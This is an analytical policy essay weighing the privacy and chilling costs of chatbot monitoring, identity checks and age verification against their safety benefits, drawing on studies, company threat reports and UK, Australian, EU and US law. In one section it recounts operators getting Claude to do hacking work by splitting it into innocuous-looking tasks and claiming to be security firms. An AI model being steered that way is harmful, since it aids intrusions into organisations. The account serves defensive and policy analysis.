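Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, tested people's willingness to speak by showing them an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq. She first reminded some of them that the government might monitor what they did online. Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* gives the number of participants as 255, while Social Science Space (2016) gives 224. Most participants supported or tolerated surveillance. Within that group, those reminded of it were more willing to speak when they thought others agreed with them and less willing when they thought others disagreed. This looks more like conformity than general silence. However, the experiment was small and concerned a public post, and participants only said what they would do.

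Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, surveyed 1,212 American internet users about several imaginary situations. The table shows the share who agreed that each would make them more careful.

| Situation | About what they say | About what they search for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The government monitors online activity | 78% | 78% |
| An internet company monitors it | 61% | 65% |
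| They personally receive a legal notice | 81% | 59% |
| A friend posts about receiving one | 76% | 77% |

The survey is unusual in comparing government and company monitoring. Company monitoring clearly worried people less, though it still worried most of them. These percentages overstate the effect on behaviour, because people can easily agree that they would be "more careful", and a careful person may ask the same question in slightly different words. The survey also had no comparison group that imagined an unmonitored internet.

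The last row is relevant to AI companies because few users will ever have a conversation reported, but many more will read about someone who did, and that may be enough to make them hesitate.

### Do these results apply to chatbots?

People have previously changed what they search for in response to a company's own use of their data. In March 2012, Google began combining each user's data across its services. Searches for sensitive terms then fell by 3–7% relative to ordinary ones, with the largest fall in searches about health, but the measured effect lasted only a month or two. Google was mostly combining data it already held, whereas an AI company may show a conversation to a reviewer, and occasionally to the police, which gives people more to worry about.

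However, monitoring can only deter users who know about it. PRISM was on front pages for months, while the rules on flagged chats are mostly in help pages and privacy policies. A user who has never heard of human review may go on confiding in the false belief that no one else could read the chat.

Chatbots also encourage people to confide in a way that a search box does not. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One had talked to a chatbot at length about a father's death. Most did nothing to protect their privacy during such conversations, and those who did often found that it limited what they could use the chatbot for. The interviews covered only people who already used chatbots, so they left out anyone whom surveillance had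 kept away.

A visible reminder can make users more careful. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a panel that helped people notice and hide private details in messages before sending them. Seven participants said the study had made them think more about privacy or become more cautious. One, who had used ChatGPT for emails and summaries without checking them for private data, began to remove or fake it where possible. Changing a client's name loses little, but changing a patient's age or the dose of a drug may make the answer wrong. The study was small and participants were asked to censor their data, so it can't show whether the caution lasted or whether people would have avoided any subject.

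Researchers call the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behaviour the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people lack the information or time to work out how a disclosure might harm them. Penney considers his Wikipedia results evidence against the paradox, since readers seemed to act on their concerns. The same chatbot user might show both patterns, talking freely about grief but never mentioning a tax problem.

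None of these studies showed different privacy notices to randomly chosen users, an experiment that would settle the question. One group might see no notice, another might learn that software checks every message, and a third that staff may read flagged chats and inform the police. The researcher would then compare how often and how frankly each group raised health, legal, sexual or political matters. Outsiders could run a small version with volunteers. Only the companies have data on real use, whereas Wikipedia publishes its view counts for anyone to analyse. Anthropic already has a tool, Clio, for studying the subjects of conversations in bulk, but using it here would subject people to the same kind of analysis whose effect was being tested.

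### When a company asks for an ID

Users notice a request for a passport or a selfie because it interrupts them, while a classifier can run unnoticed. Penney's survey suggests that personal measures are particularly discouraging. 75% of respondents said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics after receiving a legal notice addressed to them, compared with 62% under general government monitoring. A request for ID is also personal, but it would probably discourage fewer people than a legal notice would, because it doesn't accuse them of anything or threaten a penalty.

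OpenAI and Anthropic don't say on their help pages how many users give up at this point. A raw figure would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose a company asks 100,000 people for an ID and 30,000 never finish. Those 30,000 will include minors, banned users trying to return, adults who have no suitable document, people who didn't care enough about the feature, and people who objected to handing over their passport. Only the last group has been put off by the surveillance, and the company might count the first two as successes.

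An experiment could separate privacy concerns from other reasons people abandon an identity check. A company could offer some users, chosen at random, a version that passes on less information but requires the same document and effort, and is just as hard for a minor or a banned user to pass. If 85% of these users finished, compared with 70% of those given the original check, privacy would explain about half of the drop-out. The 15% who still dropped out might include people who trusted neither version.

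Even a perfect count of the people who abandon an identity check would leave out those who complete it and then change what they ask. In the earlier example, the check links Ines's legal name to her account. She may keep using Claude for work but take her questions about her marriage elsewhere.

### Who holds back

An average fall of 5% could mean that everyone asks slightly fewer sensitive questions, or that one person in 20 stops asking them. The second would be much worse, especially if those people most needed answers. Levy welcomes Penney's theory of conformity in *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, and her reply raises the question of how such effects differ between people. In Penney's survey, women and younger people were more likely to be chilled and less likely to resist or defend themselves.

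For the groups below, the reasons to expect a strong effect are good, but direct evidence from chatbots is lacking.

People in distress may hold back from telling a chatbot for fear of being referred to the police. Those who turned to it because they couldn't face telling anyone they know may then tell nobody.

An undocumented immigrant who asks how deportation hearings work may reveal their status in the question. Leaving out their name helps little if the account has their email address and payment card, and having to provide a passport would expose them further. Dissidents abroad may trust an American company more than any local one and still worry that their government could obtain the chats. The wider fall in sensitive searches outside the United States is some evidence that foreign users react more broadly.

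Security and biology researchers are likely to know about the monitoring, and their lawful questions resemble the ones it is meant to catch. A biologist might avoid naming a pathogen and get a less useful answer, or continue the research outside the company's safeguards by switching to an open-weight model on a laboratory computer. Researchers may also have more options than other users, since programmes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber let some of them give up anonymity in return for fewer refusals.

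The opinions people suppress depend on the norm they think applies. Conservatives held back their views in Morales and Samahita's experiments, but progressives might do the same in a setting with conservative norms.

### Can safeguards encourage people to speak?

Online abuse can silence people, as surveillance can. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, point out that it drives women and members of marginalised groups away from the internet. They argue that a law against such abuse can bring some of them back, partly by making clear to everyone that the abuse is unacceptable. Penney's survey offers some support. Critics expected a law against cyberbullying to reduce speech, but the survey responses suggested that it might make women more willing to share things online.

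However, 39% of all respondents said the same law would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics, while 47% expected no effect. A safeguard can encourage some people and discourage others, and an average may not show either effect.

This argument applies most clearly to places where users can hurt one another. A private conversation with Claude has no harasser to remove, so monitoring other people's chats does little to make Ines feel safer in her own. Visible safeguards might still increase use in other ways. A parent may let a teenager use an age-appropriate version of ChatGPT, and someone may confide more after a credible promise that no employee will read the chat. Many business customers struggled to accept Anthropic's 30-day storage rule and welcomed alternatives, which shows that such promises can matter.

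The chilling effect occurs even among people who trust the watcher. In Stoycheff's experiment, those who thought the surveillance was justified adjusted most to the opinions around them.

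## How much safety do these measures buy?

Monitoring has caught spies and thieves, though often after they had stolen something. Age checks seem to keep children off sites that apply them well, but children can move to sites that don't. There is hardly any public evidence on what identity checks achieve at AI companies. Nobody has published a comparison of the harm done at an AI service with and without one of these measures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

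### What monitoring caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Human operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, such as finding weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the data it copied.

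Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms. The sustained activity, which peaked at several operations a second, eventually triggered detection. Checking the pattern of activity caught what checks on single requests had missed, which supports the companies' case for keeping conversations for a while. Investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and warning the organisations affected. They needed stored records for this too, because investigators can't tell a victim what an intruder took if a filter deletes everything after scoring it.

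By then the group had already broken into "a handful" of its targets and extracted data. It also seems to have passed its access to other teams, who could carry on without Claude. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the monitoring missed it. They also can't assume that Anthropic saved the remaining targets, because some may have had good defences and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

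Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes similar cases. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of its attacks, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European governments and drone makers. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

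In one breach, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software company. Investigators who need ten days can't stop thefts this fast, but they can close the accounts before the next one and alert victims who don't yet know their data was stolen.

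Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report. This means the attackers at least lost accounts, but they may not have given up. Anthropic also shared what it learned with the authorities and published technical traces that other organisations can use to recognise the same attackers, which helps people who have never used Claude.

These cases can't show how often monitoring works, because Anthropic chose the ones it considered most notable and novel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also consists of selected cases, including romance scams and covert influence operations. Only one of Anthropic's cases, in which someone illicitly used a model's answers to train another model, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The extra safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away, but any attackers the monitoring missed would also be absent from the report.

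### Why ban counts don't measure safety

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it closed in the previous six months (January edition). It closed 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (August 2025 edition) and 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (*Platform Security*, 2025).

Anthropic very probably did not prevent eight times as much harm this spring as last autumn. The number of bans can rise because the service has more users, the classifiers have improved, the rules have become stricter, or a few spammers have opened thousands of accounts. The total also combines very different offences, including breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. Banning a harmless user in an unsupported country therefore counts as much as banning a spy.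 Banning someone who later kills may also prevent nothing, as in Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI closed the user's account without telling anyone.

Appeals give some evidence of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, users made 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or more than one for every ten appeals. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 bans from 36,000 appeals, or about one in 24. Some reversals may be second chances for people who did break the rules. But many wrongly banned users never appeal, so the number of mistaken bans is probably higher than 42,000.

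Reports of child sexual abuse material come closer to measuring a benefit, because the images are harmful in themselves. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the same six months. Of these, 12,614 (84%) came from hash matching, which compares uploads with catalogued images. Hash matching provides one of the clearest benefits of monitoring and is one of the least intrusive methods, because it does not need the user's earlier conversations.

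### Looking for one user in 100,000

People who plan serious violence are so rare that even a very good classifier will mostly flag innocent users. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

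Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they report 95% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones to the police, the police hear about 855 planners and 1,000 innocent people. The reviewers have to read the chats of about 101,000 people to do this. The service still misses 145 planners, 100 because the classifier didn't flag them and 45 because a reviewer dismissed the case.

The effect of each check is easiest to see in odds:

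odds after the check = odds before × (share of planners it flags ÷ share of others it flags)

The odds that a random user is a planner are 1 to 99,999. A flag from the classifier multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900, which brings them to about 1 to 111. A report from the reviewers multiplies them by another 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95, which brings them to about 0.86 to 1, slightly worse than even. The reviewers' 1% error rate may be optimistic, because the innocent chats they see already looked alarming, such as thrillers, dark jokes and outbursts of anger. At 5%, they would report 5,000 innocent people.

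The company can change the classifier's threshold, the score at which it flags a user. The next table adds a stricter setting, which catches 70% of planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of others, and a looser one, which catches 97% and wrongly flags 1%. The reviewers' error rates stay the same.

| Threshold | Planners flagged | Innocent users flagged | Planners reported | Innocent users reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
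| High | 700 | 10,000 | 665 | 100 |
| Middle | 900 | 100,000 | 855 | 1,000 |
| Low | 970 | 1 million | 922 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle leads to reports on 190 more planners, and for each of them, reviewers read the chats of about 470 more innocent people. Lowering it again to the low threshold adds only 67 planners, and for each of them, reviewers read the chats of more than 13,000 more innocent people. It also sends the police 9,000 more false reports, any of which could send armed officers to someone's home. A company that has just failed to report a killer will be under pressure to lower its threshold, even though each step down finds fewer additional planners and exposes more innocent people than the last.

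The same classifier's flags are much more reliable for common offences. If 1 million of the 100 million users were scammers, it would flag 900,000 of them and 99,000 innocent people, so about 90% of its flags would be right. Monitoring is therefore most accurate against everyday abuse, although people often defend it publicly as a way to prevent rare catastrophes.

Rare cases can still matter, because one massacre does more harm than a great deal of spam. But not all of the 855 reports prevented an attack, since some of the planners would have changed their minds anyway, and the police may be unable to find others or have no grounds to hold them.

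### What does a verified name add?

Identity checks may deter some misuse, since someone tempted to try a fraud may think again after showing a passport. The effect should be weaker on a spy whose government protects him or an attacker who expects to die. Checks also deter only if they come before the offence, and Anthropic's spokespeople have described checking users who were already under suspicion.

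Identity checks probably help more against banned users who return. Passports are much harder to get in bulk than email addresses, so the checks would hinder a spammer who depends on hundreds of accounts. Organised criminals have more ways around the checks, and demanding more documents gives them more to steal. Anthropic's 2026 threat report describes a group that stockpiled verified accounts on other companies' services and stole documents from people who were completing identity checks.

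A name is also misleading if the account is stolen. One hacktivist attacked European political parties and media outlets for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks. Their activity appeared under the owner's account, so a verified identity would have led investigators to the victim.

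When people misuse their own accounts, a verified name helps the police find the right person sooner. But payment details and IP addresses can often do the same, and sometimes the investigation itself reveals who someone is. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and doesn't mention an identity document in its account of the case.

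The best argument for identity checks is that they let a company help a verified defender, such as Ines, the hypothetical network engineer, while refusing strangers. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. A passport proves only that she is Ines, so the company also needs evidence that she works in security. Part of the benefit is the defensive work she can then do, which a company could measure, for example, by counting the flaws that verified users find and fix.

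Some evidence suggests that restricting access can keep attackers out. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't say whether identity checks played any part.

### Age checks in Britain and Australia

Two regulators have evaluated age checks on a national scale, though for pornography, social media and dating services, not chatbots. Since July 2025, British law has required websites and apps that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep it from children. *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, counts over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Like a ban count, this figure measures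 activity and doesn't show whether children were safer.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a given month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, so many children probably reached an age check and left.

The evidence of change over time is much weaker. Ofcom's *Children's passive online measurement* could compare only five children who visited such sites both before and after the rules took effect. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but Pornhub closed its site to new British users during the second period, which may explain part of the fall. In September Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner was complying with the law.

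Nearly half of the pornography sites the children visited had no age check. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first period and 25 sites in the second. If some of those sites carried worse material, the checks may have left him worse off. Ofcom concludes that age checks work on individual sites that apply them properly, but not yet across the sector.

On social media, the share of children who came across harmful content didn't change, although exposure to the most harmful kinds fell on some services. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some systems that infer age from behaviour, and thinks some may have missed large numbers of children. ChatGPT's age prediction also infers age from behaviour, so it may have the same problem, but OpenAI hasn't published the error rates needed to check.

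Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The companies removed access to about 4.7 million accounts within weeks, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026), a release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. The change looks smaller in the survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents described in eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026).

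| | Before the law | Three months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who had used Pinterest, which was not restricted | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Both sets of figures can be right, because a child may have accounts on several platforms, including ones they no longer use, and can watch videos on some platforms without logging in. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The fall in parents' awareness could be harmful, because a parent who doesn't know a child uses an app can't help when something goes wrong there.

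Age limits could still work despite these early results, and eSafety considers it too early to judge the policy. Among children who still had an account, the most common explanation was that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, when more of them would normally have had accounts, so the true effect may be larger than it looks. The law applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected Australian children to compare them with.

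Britain plans a similar limit in 2027. Ofcom has identified four methods it considers highly effective for telling whether someone is 16, including facial age estimation and photo ID, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. Some 16- and 17-year-olds without a valid photo ID will probably have to get one.

### Where people go instead

The best measurement of displacement comes from American states that introduced age checks for pornography sites at different times. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 devices' users across the country. They compared states where sites had restricted access with states where they had not yet done so. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top adult sites before the restrictions:

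- 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the law, and continued there;
- 30 hours continued on the restricted sites because users got around the restrictions;
- 10 hours moved to sites that ignored the law;
- 10 hours disappeared.

So only a fifth of the 50 hours that the restrictions could affect disappeared. The panel included only adults, and it missed private browsing. Pornhub also blocked everyone in most of these states instead of checking ages, so the results may not apply to a check that adults can pass. Search data also suggest that the laws had a limited effect. *Age verification and public adaptation* found that searches for a major site without checks rose by 48.1% within three months of the laws.

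Nobody has measured how easily misuse moves from one AI system to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, as one Chinese influence operator did. Someone banned from one service may go to a competitor with weaker monitoring, or to a downloadable model that no company can watch.

The harm that a ban prevents depends on how many people carry on elsewhere and how well the alternative works for them. Suppose a company bans 100 equally active scammers, and 70 of them continue with another model that makes them 80% as productive. They will do 56% of the original harm (0.7 × 0.8), so the ban prevents 44%. If the other model is just as good, the ban prevents only 30%. Better downloadable models would therefore reduce the benefit of monitoring, while the remaining users would lose as much privacy as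 before.

Innocent users may leave as well. A teenager in distress who leaves ChatGPT when asked for ID may confide instead in a chatbot with no protections for minors.

### How to find out

To measure the benefit, a company would have to compare similar users with and without a given measure. The American study could do this because states acted at different times. An AI company could make the same comparison by introducing a new check in stages and choosing at random who gets it first.

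To test identity checks, a company could start with accounts that look somewhat suspicious but not dangerous enough to need immediate action. It would ask a random half for an ID and leave the other half under ordinary monitoring. Over the next three months, reviewers who didn't know which group an account was in would record confirmed misuse. The company would also count returning offenders and innocent users who gave up, and ask other AI companies whether the same attackers had appeared on their services.

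Such a trial would need far fewer accounts than Anthropic bans every day. If 2% of these accounts went on to misuse the service and the ID check halved that to 1%, about 2,300 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

For serious violence, the same method is impractical. If one user in 100,000 planned an attack and monitoring prevented half of the attacks, each group would need about 4.7 million users to detect the effect. The comparison group would include around 47 planners, and no responsible company would leave them unmonitored for an experiment. The best substitute is to follow up every referral and publish how often the police found a real danger.

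Companies could study how storage time affects detection without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic could take its confirmed cases of misuse and rerun its detection software as if it had kept only one day of text, then a week, then 30 days. The results would show how many cases the software would have caught with each period and how much sooner, evidence that Anthropic's argument for the 30-day rule lacks. But they would leave out attackers whom the monitoring never noticed. To estimate how many there are, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged accounts, nearly all of which belong to innocent people.

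## What does the law demand, and where do its demands conflict?

Governments have acted without waiting for better evidence. Britain and Australia already require some chatbots to keep children away from sexual content, and American senators have proposed age checks for every chatbot user. Privacy law limits what companies may do with the data from such checks, but it doesn't always discourage checking, and privacy regulators have made some of the firmest demands for age checks.

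### Laws that lead companies to collect more

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | "Highly effective" age checks on services that allow or publish pornography, including through a chatbot | The company chooses, but a typed birth date alone doesn't count |
| Planned UK chatbot rules | Announced in June and July 2026; regulations to follow | A minimum age of 18 for sexual companions, and breaks for minors on other chatbots | Not yet settled |
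| Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes | In force for AI companions since March 2026 | Companions must block sexual content or check ages | The company chooses |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Extra protections for users the operator knows are minors | No age check required |
| California's AB 1043 | Signed in October 2025, to apply from January 2027 | Devices tell apps the user's age group | The account holder states the age |
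| GUARD Act | US Senate bill, introduced in October 2025 | Age checks for all chatbot users, and no AI companions for minors | Government ID or another reliable method |
| US cloud customer rule | Proposed in January 2024 | Cloud providers identify foreign customers | The provider chooses |

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for social media and search engines, so it covers chatbots unevenly. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the act if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. ChatGPT and Claude can search the web, so they probably count as search services when they do. As search services, they would have duties to protect children, but the duty to use highly effective age checks applies only to services that publish their own pornography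 or let users share pornography or certain other harmful content.

Ofcom has begun to apply that duty to AI companions. In January it opened an investigation into Novi, whose character chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). The most serious breaches of the act can bring a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

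The gaps became a political problem when people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the scandal (Tech Policy Press, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). The government's solution was to give ministers the power to bring unregulated AI services under the Online Safety Act by regulation (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Parliament approved this power in April.

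DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the technology department's response to a public consultation, also promises compulsory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, with an exemption for business and customer service bots. Breaks are a mild restriction, but they give companies another reason to collect ages. Companies could avoid collecting ages by giving everyone breaks, but adults would probably dislike them.

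Britain is also pushing services to scan more content. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, describes a draft code that the government laid before Parliament on 16 November. It recommends that relevant services where users share content look for uncatalogued child sexual abuse images. Hash matching can't find those, so services would need classifiers. The other changes Murray describes include a recommendation to ban people who generate or share such material. Either House can still reject the draft code.

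### Australia and the United States

Industry bodies drafted Australia's codes, and the regulator registered them after judging that they gave the community enough protection, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). The provider of an AI companion can comply without needing to know anyone's age by preventing its model from producing sexually explicit material for all users. To offer such material to adults, it must use appropriate age checks. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* adds that the checks must be accurate, robust, fair and reliable, and must comply with privacy law. A company that ignores a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

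Under California's SB 243, if the operator of a companion chatbot knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, it has a reason not to find out how old its users are.

AB 1043 will make it harder for developers to remain unaware of their users' ages. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system will ask for the user's age or birth date. It will then send apps a signal showing the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age group. The law requires operating system providers to send no more information than necessary. It doesn't require an ID or a selfie, so the signal will be wrong if the person setting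 up the device enters the wrong age.

As introduced, the GUARD Act would require far more data. Chatbot companies would have to freeze existing accounts until the users proved their age, and check everyone again periodically. A typed birth date would not be enough. Users would need a government ID or another commercially reasonable method that is reliable and accurate. The bill would also limit how long companies could keep the data and forbid them to sell it. But ChatGPT, which now asks only some adults for proof of age, would have to ask all of them.

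Checks on cloud customers are meant to stop foreign attackers from renting American computers under false names. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would make cloud providers collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and keep these records for two years after the account closed. A second part would have required reports on foreign customers training powerful AI models, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

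In 2023, the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower rule that would have providers verify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. Ordinary users never come close to that amount, so few people would have to identify themselves. But the rule would not catch a fraudster who needs only a chatbot subscription.

### Europe's limits on collection

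The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers chatbots that companies offer to people in Europe, and Britain has its own version. A company may collect personal data only for stated purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. It must collect no more than it needs, delete what it no longer needs, and be able to show that it has done so. If OpenAI used a birth date from an age check to choose advertisements, it would struggle to show that this use was compatible with the original purpose. If Anthropic keeps a European user's classifier scores for seven years, it needs a reason why a shorter period would not be enough.

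Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. When the law requires an age check, the company can rely on that legal obligation, and the user has no right to object. When a company checks people on its own initiative, it often relies on its "legitimate interests", and users may then object, as OpenAI invites them to do with age prediction. A law that makes checks compulsory can therefore take away users' right to object to them.

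The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Matching a selfie to a passport normally falls under this rule, but estimating an age from a face usually doesn't, as long as the software isn't used to recognise the person. A company that matches faces generally needs the user's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a flagged Claude user must either show their face or lose the account.

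Another rule restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Closing an account that someone needs for work might qualify, but moving an adult to ChatGPT's teenage version probably wouldn't. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a verification vendor whose "fail" result leads almost automatically to a ban. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as face templates.

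In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published principles for age checks. Under these principles, checks should be proportionate to the risk and should not give companies new ways to identify, locate, profile or track people. Users also need a way to challenge a wrong result. ChatGPT's age prediction spares most adults a document check, but it draws on conversation topics and hours of use, which is hard to reconcile with the principle against new profiling.

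The EU's Digital Services Act contains a more direct conflict. It requires online platforms to protect minors, but expressly does not oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission nevertheless recommended age verification for high-risk services such as pornography sites. These rules apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they don't clearly cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

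### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires a company to tell people in writing why and for how long it will keep their data, and to get their written agreement, before it scans the geometry of their faces. The company must destroy the data once it has achieved that purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. Persona's chief executive has said that customers may keep data there for at most three years. The Illinois act would not allow a company to keep the data that long if its only purpose was a single check that ended in minutes.

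People can sue without showing that anyone misused their data. They can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that repeatedly scans the same person in the same way owes damages only once. Even so, 100,000 users with valid claims for negligent violations could be owed $100 million.

Verification vendors have already faced such suits. In *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), a man sued the vendor that had checked his driving licence and selfie for an online marketplace. Onfido argued that the act didn't cover data taken from photographs, but a federal judge let the case proceed. People who had verified their identity to deliver food for DoorDash sued Persona too. Persona sought private arbitration under DoorDash's contract with its drivers, but an Illinois appeals court refused in 2024. Neither case concerned an AI chatbot,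 but both involved the kind of check that Claude users go through.

At the federal level, a law meant to protect children was the obstacle to checking users' ages. Websites generally need a parent's consent before they knowingly collect personal information from a child under 13. A company that asks for a selfie to check a user's age may therefore break the law if the user is under 13 and no parent has consented.

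The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with this in a February 2026 policy statement. It said it would not enforce the children's privacy rule against general-audience services that collect data solely to determine age, provided they use the data for nothing else, delete them promptly, keep them secure, and share them only with vendors that can protect them. The services must also tell users what they are collecting and choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. The statement covers only the FTC's own enforcement, so it gives no protection against a lawsuit in Illinois.

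### When privacy regulators ask for age checks

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It complained, among other things, that OpenAI did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million, citing the lack of age checks along with its handling of training data and a data breach. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

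The annulment means companies can't treat the Garante's decision as settled law, but the Garante has demanded age checks elsewhere. In 2025 it fined the company behind Replika, an AI companion, €5 million, again partly because age checks were missing. This history may explain why Persona can ask ChatGPT users in Italy for both a selfie and an ID, though OpenAI gives no reason.

Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reasons in a similar way. Ofcom and the ICO's joint statement *Age Assurance* (March 2026) says that a service generally has no lawful basis for processing the data of children it doesn't admit. The service therefore has to keep them out, and the ICO doesn't consider a typed birth date or profiling effective for this. In February 2026, the ICO fined Reddit more than £14 million for using children's data unlawfully, in part because the site lacked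 effective age checks.

This creates a difficulty for Claude, which is only for adults. When Anthropic looks for signs in conversations that a user is under 18, it can identify a child only by processing messages it should not have had. A check at sign-up would avoid this, but every adult would have to go through it. ChatGPT is open to teenagers, so the ICO would let OpenAI separate them from adults using a method proportionate to the risk. OpenAI would still need an effective way to exclude children under 13.

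Ofcom and the ICO also describe an option that requires less proof of age. A service that admits children and isn't sure enough of its users' ages must apply the standards of the ICO's children's code to everyone, so adults would get privacy protections such as high-privacy settings by default without proving their age. This option doesn't help a service whose content is lawful only for adults.

### Keeping minors out without keeping the evidence

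Suppose Ines, the fictional network engineer, is in London and signs up for a companion chatbot that can write and illustrate sexual scenes. The company must keep minors out, retain no more data than it needs, and be able to prove that it checked her age. Ofcom and the ICO expect it to finish the check before showing her any pornography and to make sure that any proof of age she presents is her own.

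Ines takes a selfie, and a vendor's software estimates that she is 33. The company could now keep any of the following records.

| Record | Use in keeping minors out | Treatment under privacy law | Value as proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfie | Needed until the result is ready | Delete unless there is a specific reason to keep it | Shows what the software saw |
| Estimated age | Needed for comparison with the challenge age | Delete, since "passed" is enough | Little |
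| "Adult" mark on the account | Saves Ines from a new check at every visit | Keep while the account is open | Shows that she passed |
| Date and method of the check | Lets the company recheck people if a method turns out to be faulty | Keep for a limited time | Shows how she passed |
| Accuracy tests, thresholds, and totals of passes and failures | Show whether the system works | Few limits if nobody is identifiable | Shows how well the system works |
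| Written assessment of privacy risks | None | Compulsory for high-risk uses of data | Shows that the company considered alternatives |

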